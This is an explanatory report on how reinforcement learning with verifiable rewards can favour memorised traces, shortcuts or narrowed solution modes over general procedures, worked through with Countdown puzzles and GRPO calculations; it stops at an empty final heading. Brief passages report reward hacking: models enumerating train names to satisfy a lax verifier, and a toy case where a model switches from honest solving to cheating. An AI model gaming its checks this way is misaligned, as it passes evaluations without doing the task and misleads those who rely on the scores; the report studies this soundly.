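# Why reinforcement learning can memorise successful traces instead of learning a procedure

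## What counts as learning a procedure, and what does training see?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers of large language models use it heavily for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, because a program can check the answers. Accuracy on such problems usually rises, but it is less clear what the model has learned. It may have acquired a working method, or it may be repeating whatever scored well on those problems before. The model will score well on its training problems in either case, so the difference shows only when the problems change.

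### One puzzle, four attempts

The arithmetic puzzle Countdown is a convenient example. It comes from a long-running television game, and *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) analyses it mathematically. The television game uses six numbers. Language-model researchers mostly use three or four, and ask for an expression that equals a target and uses each number exactly once, with the four basic operations and parentheses. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives the example of reaching 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. One answer is 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, and another is 4 × 9 − 5 − 7.

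A language model receives the puzzle as a prompt and writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A *trace* is the complete response, including the reasoning and the answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one, so the same prompt can produce many traces. The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over traces given a prompt. A *rollout* is a trace that the current policy produces during training. The *starting model* is the model before reinforcement learning, which papers often call the base model.

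Suppose the model produces four rollouts for the puzzle, ending in these answers:

- A: 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, which is 24.
- B: 4 × 9 − 5 − 7, which is 24.
- C: 4 + 5 + 7 + 9, which is 25.
- D: 4 × 7 − 4, which is 24 but uses the 4 twice and leaves out the 5 and the 9.

A *verifier*, a program that checks an output and returns the reward, now scores them. The Countdown verifier whose source code Oumi (2025) published extracts the equation that the model marked as its answer, compares its numbers with those in the puzzle, and computes its value. It returns 1 if the numbers match and the value equals the target. With the default settings, it returns 0 otherwise. So A and B earn 1, while C and D earn 0. The program does not check the reasoning above the answer, so a rollout that guessed 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 earns the same reward as one that found it by orderly search.

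This arrangement is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model, a second network that scores outputs, with a verification function.

A reward of 1 means little until one knows what the model usually earns on that prompt. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward and often rescale the result, which gives the *advantage*. If it is positive, the update reinforces the rollout; if it is negative, the update suppresses it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the version that most of the experiments on this question use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and computes

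advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In the example, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of +1 and C and D each get −1. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, whether it belongs to a useful step or an idle one. *DeepSeekMath* described the method with a learned reward model scoring the rollouts. RLVR uses the same formula, but a verifier gives each rollout a score of zero or one, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains.

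One more quantity is needed to describe the results. If a single trace is correct with probability p, then k independent traces all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. Researchers score a whole test set by averaging pass@k over its problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show a programming problem that their model solved with probability 0.005 per sample. At k = 100, the formula gives a probability of about 0.39 that at least one attempt succeeds.

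In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, count the number that are correct, c, and compute the chance that k samples chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Pass@k at large k detects solutions that the model can produce but rarely does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used it to argue that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability, a conclusion still in dispute. They also acknowledge that in mathematics, a large k gives faulty reasoning more chances to reach the right number.

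### Three outcomes that share the name "memorisation"

Suppose that after training, the model answers the puzzle correctly every time. People who suspect that it has "just memorised" something may mean any of three things.

The model may hold a *memorised trace*, meaning that the output has become likely for this particular prompt but the model can't solve changed instances of the problem. If the four numbers stay the same and the target changes to 22, the model fails, although 4 × 5 + 9 − 7 would work. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition that covers only near-exact copies of training examples. That definition is awkward for reinforcement learning, because the training set may contain only prompts and answers, while the model writes the traces itself.

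Reinforcement learning seems to leave signs of which prompts a model trained on. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, planted known problems in a training set. After training, they had the model solve each problem, showed it its own solution, and asked for a different one. They then compared the entropy of the two attempts, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each token. The second attempt's entropy profile tended to stay closer to the first's on planted problems than on problems the model had not trained on. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, looked for signs of training in the network's internal representations and found, among other things, greater sensitivity to perturbation under contamination. Both results are evidence that the model was exposed to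 a problem, but neither establishes that it memorised a trace in the full sense, because a model can repeat one solution path on a familiar problem and still solve an altered version.

The suspicion may instead concern *narrowing*, in which the policy's probability concentrates on fewer solution modes while accuracy holds or rises. A *solution mode* is a class of correct traces that solve a problem in the same way, or that reach the same one of several valid answers. For example, a policy that used to split its successes between 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 might now always give the first. Zhou and Li observed narrowing over the course of RLVR on Countdown. Narrowing need not be tied to particular prompts, however. Tao and colleagues first tried low entropy alone as a sign of exposure and found it unreliable, because the policy's outputs had also become near-deterministic on problems outside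 the training set.

Or the model may have found a *shortcut*, a strategy that earns the reward on the training tasks without the method the task was meant to require. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the subsequence is 335, 452, 606 and its length is 3. When the reward depended only on the length, the trained model gave the right length more consistently than the starting model, but it did not get better at giving the subsequence itself. The model stopped writing out its work within a few updates, which could be part of the explanation, but the subsequences remained poor even when a small bonus for keeping the reasoning format brought the longer responses back. The test lists also differed in length from the training lists, so the model was not getting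 the lengths right by reciting stored outputs.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an even plainer case. A model is given a set of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and must write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A verifier accepts this list if it checks only whether the rule labels each given train correctly. The list is useless for any other train, but a model can write a new list for a set of trains it hasn't seen before, so this is a shortcut rather than a memorised trace.

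### Why few solutions can be fine and many can be bad

Narrowing is the outcome most easily mistaken for a failure to learn. In Countdown, exhaustive search tries every way to choose two of the available numbers, combine them with one of the operations, put the result back, and repeat until one number is left. With four numbers there are six possible pairs at the first step, three at the second and one at the third, each with four operations, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives the same figure. A model that tried these paths in a fixed order and stopped at the first hit would solve every solvable four-number puzzle. It would also return the same equation every time it was given a particular puzzle, so it would look as narrow as possible by any count of distinct solutions.

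In some problem families, each instance has only one correct answer. Alam and Rastogi's other task is to pick the largest set of activities whose times do not overlap, in instances with exactly one best set. A short rule finds this set by sorting the activities by finishing time, taking the earliest, skipping everything that overlaps with it, and repeating with the rest. In one of their examples, five activities finish at 06:14, 07:24, 08:23, 09:28 and 10:18. The rule takes the first, skips the second because it starts at 06:09, takes the third, skips the fourth because it starts at 07:29, and takes the last, which starts at 08:24. A model that always followed this rule would have only one solution mode, and that would not be a flaw.

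The opposite combination also occurs. At an early checkpoint in one of Zhou and Li's training runs, the model solved Countdown puzzles on about 5 percent of single attempts but had a pass@256 of about 60 percent, with a wider spread of distinct solutions than at any other checkpoint they list for that run. The model had breadth without a dependable method, though the figures alone don't rule out a sound method carried out with many errors. The number of solution modes therefore indicates how much repeated sampling will help, but is weak evidence of whether the model has a procedure.

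### A procedure is success that survives changes

From here on, this report defines a *procedure* by behaviour, as a method that yields correct answers across the instances of a problem family, including instances outside the training set. The evidence for a procedure is continued success after controlled changes to the instance, where the tester knows what each change affects. Listing the numbers as 9, 4, 7, 5 changes the prompt but not the mathematics. Changing the target makes a memorised equation wrong but requires the same kind of search. Adding a fifth number makes the search longer. A test whose instances differ from the training instances in such a way, for instance in length or rules, is an *out-of-distribution test*. For example, Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game in which four cards must make 24, with jack, queen and king all counting as 10, then tested them with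 the same cards counting as 11, 12 and 13.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned the idea into a score. Their puzzles concern people who always lie or always tell the truth, and a program can alter one statement and recompute the answer. The memorisation score is

(puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) / all puzzles.

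If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those after the change, the score is (90 − 60)/100 = 0.30. A model that solves nothing also scores 0, so a low score suggests reasoning only when accuracy is high.

Neither that formula nor the results give a yes-or-no answer to whether a model has learned a procedure. Xie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, so their results do not apply directly to reinforcement learning. With more training, the models memorised more of the training puzzles, but their accuracy on unseen puzzles also improved, including on puzzles with a different number of people. Among the training puzzles a model solved, the share it got wrong after a change went down. Rewording a puzzle caused fewer failures than altering its logic. A model can therefore have a procedure that works when the names change but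 fails when the statements do, so whether it counts as having a procedure depends on which changes the procedure is expected to handle.

Chu and colleagues' card game illustrates the same point for reinforcement learning. In the text version, training on one rule raised success under a second rule, which the model never trained on, from 11.5 to 15.0 percent. This is transfer, but the model still failed about 85 percent of the games under the second rule.

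A model may fail such a test because it ignored the change, even if it can do the task. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) separates competence at the task from adherence to the altered instruction, and reports that adherence degraded quickly during supervised fine-tuning. For example, a model that keeps counting the king as 10 after the rule changes may be doing correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers. A shortcut can also survive a change if the verifier doesn't enforce the intended task. If the trains in Helff and colleagues' task are renamed and the model answers again, a model that lists trains will list the new names and pass. Their test instead holds the model's original answer fixed and applies it to the renamed trains, so a rule such as "a train with a red car" still works but a list of the old names fails.

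Training reward measures much less than this, because RLVR maximises only the average reward over the training prompts. On a fixed set of 1,000 Countdown puzzles, a stored list of 1,000 correct equations and an exhaustive search would both earn an average reward of 1. If the developers generate new puzzles at every step, the list no longer earns reward, and reward begins to reflect transfer, but only to puzzles that the generator makes. If it makes only four-number puzzles, a method that solves all of them but fails with five numbers would still earn full reward.

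## How does one update move probability between possible solutions?

Reward alone doesn't determine whether the model ends up with a stored list of equations or a working search. The outcome also depends on which traces the model already produces and how each update shifts probability among them. For a single prompt, we can calculate this shift by hand.

Take a Countdown puzzle again and sort every possible trace into three classes. Traces in L guess an equation and happen to hit the target. Traces in P reach the target by an orderly search. W holds everything that earns 0. Give each class i an adjustable number θ_i, called a *logit*, and let the *softmax* function turn the logits into probabilities:

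π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a class whose logit stays the same loses probability if the others rise.

A real language model has logits for the next token, not for a whole class of traces, and the probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities. But most of the theory treats a response as a single choice. For example, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analyses one-token responses and treats a longer response as a series of one-token cases.

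### The likelier correct solution gains more

Let r_i be the reward for class i, and let J = Σ π_i r_i be the average reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, J is the total probability of a correct answer.

The policy gradient raises the log-probability of each sampled trace in proportion to its reward. If the model samples class a, the derivative of log π_a with respect to θ_i is 1 − π_i when i is the sampled class and −π_i when it isn't. Now multiply by the reward and average over everything the model might sample. The 1 appears only when the model samples class i, which happens with probability π_i, so it contributes π_i r_i. The −π_i appears whatever the model samples, and the average reward is J, so it contributes −π_i J. The expected change in logit i, per unit of step size, is therefore

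π_i (r_i − J).

The term in brackets is how much better the class does than the policy's current average, and π_i is how often the model samples that class. L and P both earn 1, so their bracketed terms are equal, but their probabilities can differ. Suppose L, P and W start with probabilities 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. Then J is 0.10, and the logit of L grows by 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, while the logit of P grows by only 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018.

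In general, the logarithm of the ratio π_L/π_P grows by (π_L − π_P)(1 − J), which is positive when L is more likely than P and the model still sometimes fails. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, calls this effect "rich-get-richer" and proves that the ratio keeps rising if training follows the average update in continuous time. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) describe the same shift towards whichever correct answer starts out more probable in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*.

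The ratio of L's probability to P's can grow without limit. Under the average update, exp(−θ_L) and exp(−θ_P) fall at the same speed, so the difference between them stays constant. If each solution's weight, exp(θ_i), starts equal to its probability, then exp(−θ_P) starts at 50 and exp(−θ_L) at 12.5, a difference of 37.5. Since exp(−θ_L) can't drop below zero, exp(−θ_P) can't drop below 37.5. The weight of P can therefore rise from 0.02 to at most 0.027, while the weight of L has no upper bound. P's probability first climbs to about 0.047 because W's falls, and by then L's is about 0.54. P's probability then declines, returning to 0.024 when L's reaches 0.92 and approaching zero in the limit. The last part is slow because the factor 1 − J shrinks as failures become rare.

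If the orderly search had started at 0.08 and the guess at 0.02, training would have favoured the search in the same way, so the effect does not depend on L being a guess. It also does not involve sampling noise.

### Training on the model's own successes

With 0/1 rewards and no baseline, a failed rollout adds nothing to the update. A successful one adds the gradient of its own log-probability, as it would in supervised fine-tuning. The update is therefore maximum-likelihood training on the model's own successes, which adjusts the model to make them as probable as possible. Yao and colleagues note that the GRPO objective reduces to this if every advantage equals 1 and the batch contains only correct responses.

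Class i makes up a share q_i = π_i r_i / J of the successes. A maximum-likelihood step on those successes changes logit i by q_i − π_i. Multiplying this change by J gives π_i (r_i − J), which matches the formula.

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, reinforcement learning draws new samples after each update. Suppose a developer instead collects successes once, when L supplies 80 percent of them and P supplies 20 percent, and fine-tunes the model on that set until its outputs match those proportions. The model would then produce L with probability 0.8 and P with probability 0.2, making P ten times likelier than before. In reinforcement learning, once L has gained a little on P, the next batch contains a little more L, and nothing in the training data preserves the original ratio of four to one.

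Adding a baseline doesn't change the average update, because giving every class the same reward moves no logit on average. Within an individual batch, however, failures now lower the logit of their own class, and successes get more weight when they are rare.

### Two groups of eight

GRPO samples rollouts in small groups. With a group of 8, a step size of 1, and the update averaged over the group, the logit for class i moves by N_i A_i / 8, where N_i is the number of rollouts in class i and A_i is the advantage each of them received. The −π_i terms cancel because the advantages within a group always sum to zero.

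In case (a) the model rarely succeeds, and the group contains one L, seven W and no P. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. In case (b) the model already succeeds often, and the group contains six L, two W and no P. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

| Case | Class | Before | Rollouts | Advantage of each | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
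| (a) | L | 0.08 | 1 | +2.65 | +0.33 | 0.143 |
| (a) | P | 0.02 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.026 |
| (a) | W | 0.90 | 7 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.831 |
| (b) | L | 0.70 | 6 | +0.58 | +0.43 | 0.836 |
| (b) | P | 0.05 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.039 |
| (b) | W | 0.25 | 2 | −1.73 | −0.43 | 0.126 |

The last column is each starting probability multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then divided by the total of these products. In (a) the total is 0.778, because W held most of the probability and shrank. Dividing by a number below 1 raises P from 0.02 to 0.026 even though its logit didn't move. In (b) the total is 1.291, because L held most of the probability and grew, so dividing by it lowers P from 0.05 to 0.039. An orderly search that the model never tried therefore becomes slightly more likely after the first group and less likely after the second.

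At a probability of 0.05, P will be missing from about two groups in three. A single appearance isn't enough for it to recover. If the group in (b) had held five L, one P and two W, P's probability would still have fallen to 0.044. P would have to make up two of the six successes to avoid falling. Even an enormous group whose composition matched the probabilities exactly would lower P to about 0.041. Most of P's fall in (b) therefore comes from L being far more common than P, and P's chance absence from that group adds only a little.

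A group contributes nothing to the update when its eight rollouts all fail or all succeed, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. At the starting point of (a), about 43 percent of groups contain no success, so they don't help the model find one.

### When does a finite batch suppress correct solutions?

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, turn this reversal into a general account. They call an update *moderate sharpening* if no correct mode loses probability, and *over-sharpening* if any correct mode does. Their starting point is an idealised objective, namely the average advantage minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. They assume that the modes don't overlap, that all correct modes share one advantage of zero or more, and that all incorrect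 modes share one of zero or less. The best policy is then

π*(o) = π_ref(o) exp(A(o)/β) / Z,

where π_ref(o) is the starting model's probability for mode o, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every correct mode gets the same multiplier. Z is an average of all the multipliers, so it can't exceed the largest one, and no correct mode can fall. The ratio between correct modes also stays where it began. With β = 1 and the advantages from case (b), this optimum would raise P from 0.05 to about 0.065.

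For a batch of G rollouts, they replace the exponent with N_i A_i/(βG) and call the new normaliser Z′. With β = 1 this is exactly the calculation in the table, where Z′ was 0.778 and 1.291. A mode with no rollouts gets a multiplier of 1, so its probability is simply divided by Z′, and it falls whenever Z′ is above 1. Their third theorem says when that must happen. If p is the share of correct rollouts in the batch and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

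Z′ ≥ 1 + p(1 − p)Δ / (βσ),

where Δ is the probability of the least likely correct mode in the batch minus that of the most likely incorrect one. In (b), Δ is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and the bound guarantees that Z′ is at least 1.19. In (a), Δ is −0.82 and the bound guarantees nothing. So once every correct mode in the batch is likelier than every incorrect mode in it, all the missing modes lose ground together, whether they are right or wrong.

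The published proof of the batch formula drops a factor of 1/π(o_i) from the exponent between two lines, so the formula does not maximise the objective that the proof begins with. The conclusion about missing modes still holds, because their term is zero with or without the factor. The full formula is also valid when interpreted as a single GRPO step of size 1/β on a table of logits, starting from π_ref, and the bound on Z′ holds for that step.

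Fan and colleagues contrast infinite samples with finite ones. The calculations above suggest that the KL penalty matters at least as much. Even with exact averages, P goes to zero if there is no penalty. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, so the optimum keeps P in proportion to L. If β is zero, every policy that always succeeds is equally good, including one that only produces L. In practice the penalty is also weaker than the ideal formula implies. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this form of KL divergence barely penalises a policy for rarely visiting a region that the starting model used to visit.

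Fan and colleagues also ran a small simulation, and its results support this account. They trained a softmax classifier on inputs representing Persian cats and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian" as correct labels. After 500 steps, every setting had nearly all the probability on one label, and which one depended on chance in early sampling. Larger groups delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The collapse was fastest with raw rewards and slowest with normalised advantages. One likely reason is that with raw rewards, a group with only correct answers still reinforces whichever label it contains, while under GRPO such a group has no effect. Fan and colleagues propose one correction to the advantages and another to the sampling.

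### Premature commitment

The role of luck was already known from the *bandit problem*, an older and simpler setting in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and earns a reward for each choice. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes a vicious cycle that arises when an agent learns only from its own choices. A bad update makes the policy worse, the worse policy collects worse samples, and those samples lead to more bad updates.

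The simplest case has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The learner uses *natural policy gradient*, a variant of policy gradient that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, so rare actions get large updates. With the baseline fixed at −1, even a reward of 0 is above the baseline, so choosing the worthless action makes it more likely. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the share of runs that settled on the worthless action rose with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 percent.

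Baselines are usually justified as a way to reduce noise, but they can also change which action a policy settles on when the noise is the same. Chung and colleagues took three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0 and compared a high and a low baseline that give equally noisy updates. Under the low baseline, some runs locked on to the action worth 0.7. Under the high one, all 15 plotted runs reached the best action. Most rewards exceed a low baseline, so the policy commits to whatever it has just tried. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) extends the analysis to a baseline equal to the policy's current average reward, which is roughly what the group mean in GRPO estimates. With that baseline, natural policy gradient converges to the best action even though the noise remains unbounded, which the paper attributes to less aggressive updates.

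*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) makes "aggressive" precise with a *committal rate*, which measures how fast the probability of all other actions shrinks if the learner happens to choose the same action at every step. If that probability is 1/(t + 1) at step t, the chance of never trying another action in the first T steps is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero as T grows, so the learner eventually tries one. If it is 1/2^t, the learner has about a 29 percent chance of never trying another action. Plain softmax policy gradient shrinks the probability of the alternatives at roughly the slower of these rates, and Mei and colleagues prove that it converges to the best action. Natural policy gradient without a suitable baseline shrinks it exponentially, and can get stuck forever on any action. Mei and colleagues also prove that a learner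 without outside information about which actions are best can't both be certain of finding the best one and converge at a rate faster than 1/t.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. Mei and colleagues treat natural policy gradient as the prototype of PPO, the algorithm GRPO is derived from, but their theorems cover only a single table of actions with noiseless rewards. They also assume that exactly one action is best. In RLVR, several modes usually tie for best, and then the theorem about plain policy gradient does not ensure that P keeps any probability. A policy that always produces L earns a reward of 1 on every attempt, which is success by the theorem's standard.

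Ties also make training more sensitive to chance. Geodesic simulated two equally good actions that started with equal probability. The exact update would keep them equal, but with finite samples, some runs drifted to one action and some to the other. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the spread. The first few samples happen to favour one action, and the rich-get-richer effect then amplifies the difference. Two training runs from the same starting model could therefore settle on different methods.

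### Can a neglected solution recover?

Yao and colleagues argue that early commitment may be only the first of two stages. Their toy model has three actions. The first is common and earns a positive reward, the second is rare and earns a higher reward, and the third is common and earns nothing. In the exploitation stage, the model mostly samples the first and third actions, so the first becomes more likely, the third becomes less likely, and the probability of the second barely changes. Eventually the first action dominates, and the average reward settles near the reward for that action. In the exploration stage, when the model samples the second action, that action gets a positive advantage and the first gets a negative one, so the second overtakes the first.

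The recovery requires the second action to have the higher reward. If L and P both earn exactly 1, every rollout in a group that contains only L and P has zero advantage, so nothing raises P's probability. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that verifier rewards are 0 or 1, but justify unequal values by the importance ratio, which GRPO uses to correct for changes in the policy since it generated the rollouts. That seems a weak basis for a lasting preference, because the ratio measures those changes and not the quality of the solution.

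Averaging over prompts gives a better reason for unequal rewards. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 60 percent of prompts and a procedure on 90 percent, and the model chooses between them in the same way for every prompt. Early on, it uses the shortcut with probability 0.30 and the procedure with probability 0.01, and fails the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.189, so the shortcut's logit grows by 0.123 and the procedure's by only 0.007. Later, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.05. The average reward is now 0.609, slightly above the shortcut's average of 0.6, so the shortcut's logit falls by 0.008 while the procedure's rises by 0.015. The procedure can eventually catch up, provided it hasn't become so rare that the model never samples it.

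The same mechanism works for any solution that earns more reward, so late recovery favours a procedure only when the procedure scores best. Geodesic considers a model that can honestly solve 80 percent of its tasks but could earn the reward on all of them by cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest method first, then switches to cheating with more training.

There is little evidence for a second stage in actual language models. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, and tracked the entropy of its outputs on test problems. Entropy fell sharply under standard GRPO. It fell and then rose under modified algorithms, including one that learns only from rollouts scoring below their group's average. Rising entropy is consistent with neglected solutions regaining probability, but it could also mean that the model has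 become less certain about its wording.

### What one prompt teaches another

A model with a separate table of logits for every prompt cannot explain generalisation, because updating a table only moves probability among the outputs for that prompt. Training on a thousand puzzles would adjust a thousand tables and leave the table for the next puzzle unchanged, however good the method in P is. All generalisation must come from parameters that prompts share.

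The effect of sharing has a simple form for small steps. If the model updates on a trace y for prompt x with advantage A, Nguyen and colleagues show that the log-probability of a trace y′ for another prompt x′ changes by approximately

step size × A × K,

where K is the dot product of two gradients, one for the log-probability of y given x and one for that of y′ given x′. If K is positive, reinforcing y also makes y′ more likely. If it is negative, reinforcing y makes y′ less likely. If it is zero, the two prompts behave like separate tables. The formula contains no term for whether y′ is correct.

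Suppose that in case (b) half of each logit change carries over to a second puzzle, which the model never trained on and where the three classes also start with probabilities 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. If the type of guess in L also works on the second puzzle, the update raises the model's chance of solving it from 0.75 to 0.82. If the guess fails there and only the orderly search works, the same update lowers the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.045.

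Fan and colleagues analyse how a collapse could spread this way. They make three assumptions about related prompts:

- Reinforcing a correct response to one prompt doesn't reduce the logit of a correct response to the other.
- The influence between responses weakens by a fixed factor in going from one prompt to the other.
- A response influences itself more than it influences different responses.

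These assumptions imply a minimum gain, on the second prompt, for a mode that appeared in the batch, and a maximum gain for a mode that didn't. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, the most common mode in the batch becomes more probable relative to the alternatives on the second prompt, even though the model wasn't training on that prompt. This is more likely when one mode takes up most of the batch, and when updates that raise one mode's probability do little to raise the others'.

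They tested the first and third assumptions on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with random pairs of questions from the school-mathematics dataset GSM8K. The gradients for different questions pointed in similar directions, and a response influenced itself more than it influenced others. They didn't test the assumption of a fixed factor. All the questions come from one dataset, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from shared mathematics and how much from shared format.

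In their cat simulation, training only on Persians made the classifier less likely to label a Siamese as "Siamese", and the probability fell further when the two inputs were more alike. Collapse can therefore spread from one input to another, but this isn't necessarily bad. If a run had settled on "Cat" for Persians, that label would also be correct for a Siamese, whereas "Persian" would be wrong. The spread is useful when the behaviour that training favours also works on other prompts.

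Nguyen and colleagues looked for such effects in full-sized training runs. They sampled correct solutions from the starting model and measured how updates changed their probability on prompts outside the current batch. As training went on, updates increasingly made these old solutions less likely, an effect they call negative interference. This could happen because the model switched to different correct solutions, not because it forgot how to solve the problems. But between pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference was associated with larger drops in pass@128, so the model apparently lost some of the old solutions without replacing them.

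In their clearest example, Qwen2.5-Math models reason sometimes in program code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems at the start, and training moved the model steadily towards it. Code had been more accurate on Minerva, one of the test sets, but the model abandoned it there too, and its performance declined on the problems where it had relied on code. Overall, GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on Minerva from 16.8 to 24.0 percent but lowered its pass@256 from 70.7 to 65.1 percent.

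## Why can a correct-answer reward not tell a procedure from a lucky path?

A guess and an orderly search earn the same reward when they reach the same answer. The reward can distinguish them only by how often each succeeds, and that difference can disappear on a fixed set of training prompts.

### Two policies with a perfect score

Take one prompt and divide all possible traces into those the verifier accepts and those it rejects. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write the policy gradient for that prompt as

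J(1 − J)(g⁺ − g⁻),

where J is again the total probability of a correct answer. The term g⁺ is the average gradient of the log-probability over accepted traces, weighted by how often the policy produces each one, and g⁻ is the same average over rejected traces. If probability moves from one accepted trace to another, J stays the same, whatever the two traces contain.

The stored list of equations and the exhaustive search from earlier both earn full reward on a fixed set of puzzles. J is 1 on every puzzle for both, so the gradient and all of GRPO's advantages are zero. Further training on those puzzles therefore can't turn the list into a search. A KL penalty could still move the policy, but only towards the starting model.

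In practice J rarely reaches exactly 1. At a success rate of 99 percent, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no failure, so they produce no update. The other groups produce an update, but it strengthens whatever the policy already does when it succeeds. If the policy reproduces stored traces and occasionally makes a mistake in one, the update makes it reproduce them more reliably.

### One score for every token

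The reward also doesn't distinguish the steps that mattered from those that didn't. Suppose that in one rollout on the 4, 5, 7, 9 puzzle, the model first writes 9 × 4 = 35, drops the idea, tries a few combinations in no particular order, and lands on 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. The false multiplication gets the same positive advantage as the final equation. In another rollout, the model searches systematically but makes a mistake in the last line, so all its useful steps get a negative advantage.

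Some of this averages out over many rollouts. If each point in a trace had its own table of logits, the expected change in the logit of a possible next token, before GRPO's rescaling, would be

(probability of reaching that point) × (probability of the token) × (chance of success after the token − chance of success before it).

A filler phrase doesn't change the chance of a correct answer, so the updates to its probability cancel out on average, though in a small group of samples it may happen to appear mostly in the correct ones. An error that the model always corrects later doesn't change the chance either, so the average update doesn't discourage it. An unjustified leap to the right answer raises the chance, so training reinforces it. Even with unlimited samples, then, training reinforces tokens for leading to an accepted answer, regardless of whether the reasoning is valid.

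### A model that mostly guesses

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with five options. In 1 percent of its rollouts, it uses a procedure that succeeds 95 percent of the time. In the other 99 percent, it guesses and succeeds 20 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.0095 + 0.198 = 0.2075, so about 95 percent of the successes that training reinforces are guesses. In a large group of rollouts, a lucky guess and a correct answer from the procedure both get an advantage of +1.95. In a group of 16 rollouts, there is about an 85 percent chance that none uses the procedure.

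The average update still favours the procedure. If the model makes a single choice between the two methods for all questions, the procedure's logit rises by 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.2075) = 0.0074 per unit of step size, and the logit for guessing falls by the same amount. The average advantage is +1.83 for a rollout that uses the procedure and −0.02 for a guess. The advantages in a group of only guesses sum to zero, so these groups don't change the balance between the methods. All of the procedure's expected gain comes from the remaining 15 percent of groups.

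This assumes that guesses keep succeeding only 20 percent of the time, which is reasonable if every question is new and the correct letters follow no pattern. If the same question keeps coming back, guessing splits into five behaviours, one for each letter. Only the right letter is rewarded, and it is rewarded every time. It starts with a probability of 0.198 on that question, and training raises its logit by 0.198 × 0.7925 = 0.157, about 21 times as fast as the procedure's.

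Suppose an outside observer picks one of the model's methods at random, in the proportions above, and watches it answer several independent questions. The odds that it is the procedure start at 1 to 99, and each success multiplies them by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The probability rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent after one success, 19 percent after two, 52 percent after three and 96 percent after five. Three successes on the same question would be much weaker evidence, because a guesser who sticks to the winning letter would also have them.

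The observer makes that inference, not the policy-gradient update. The update does not track how a method did on earlier questions, and it gives a third success in a row no extra weight for being the third. Varied questions instead help training by keeping the success rate of guessing at 20 percent, so guesses continue to receive less than the average reward.

### How much one reward can teach

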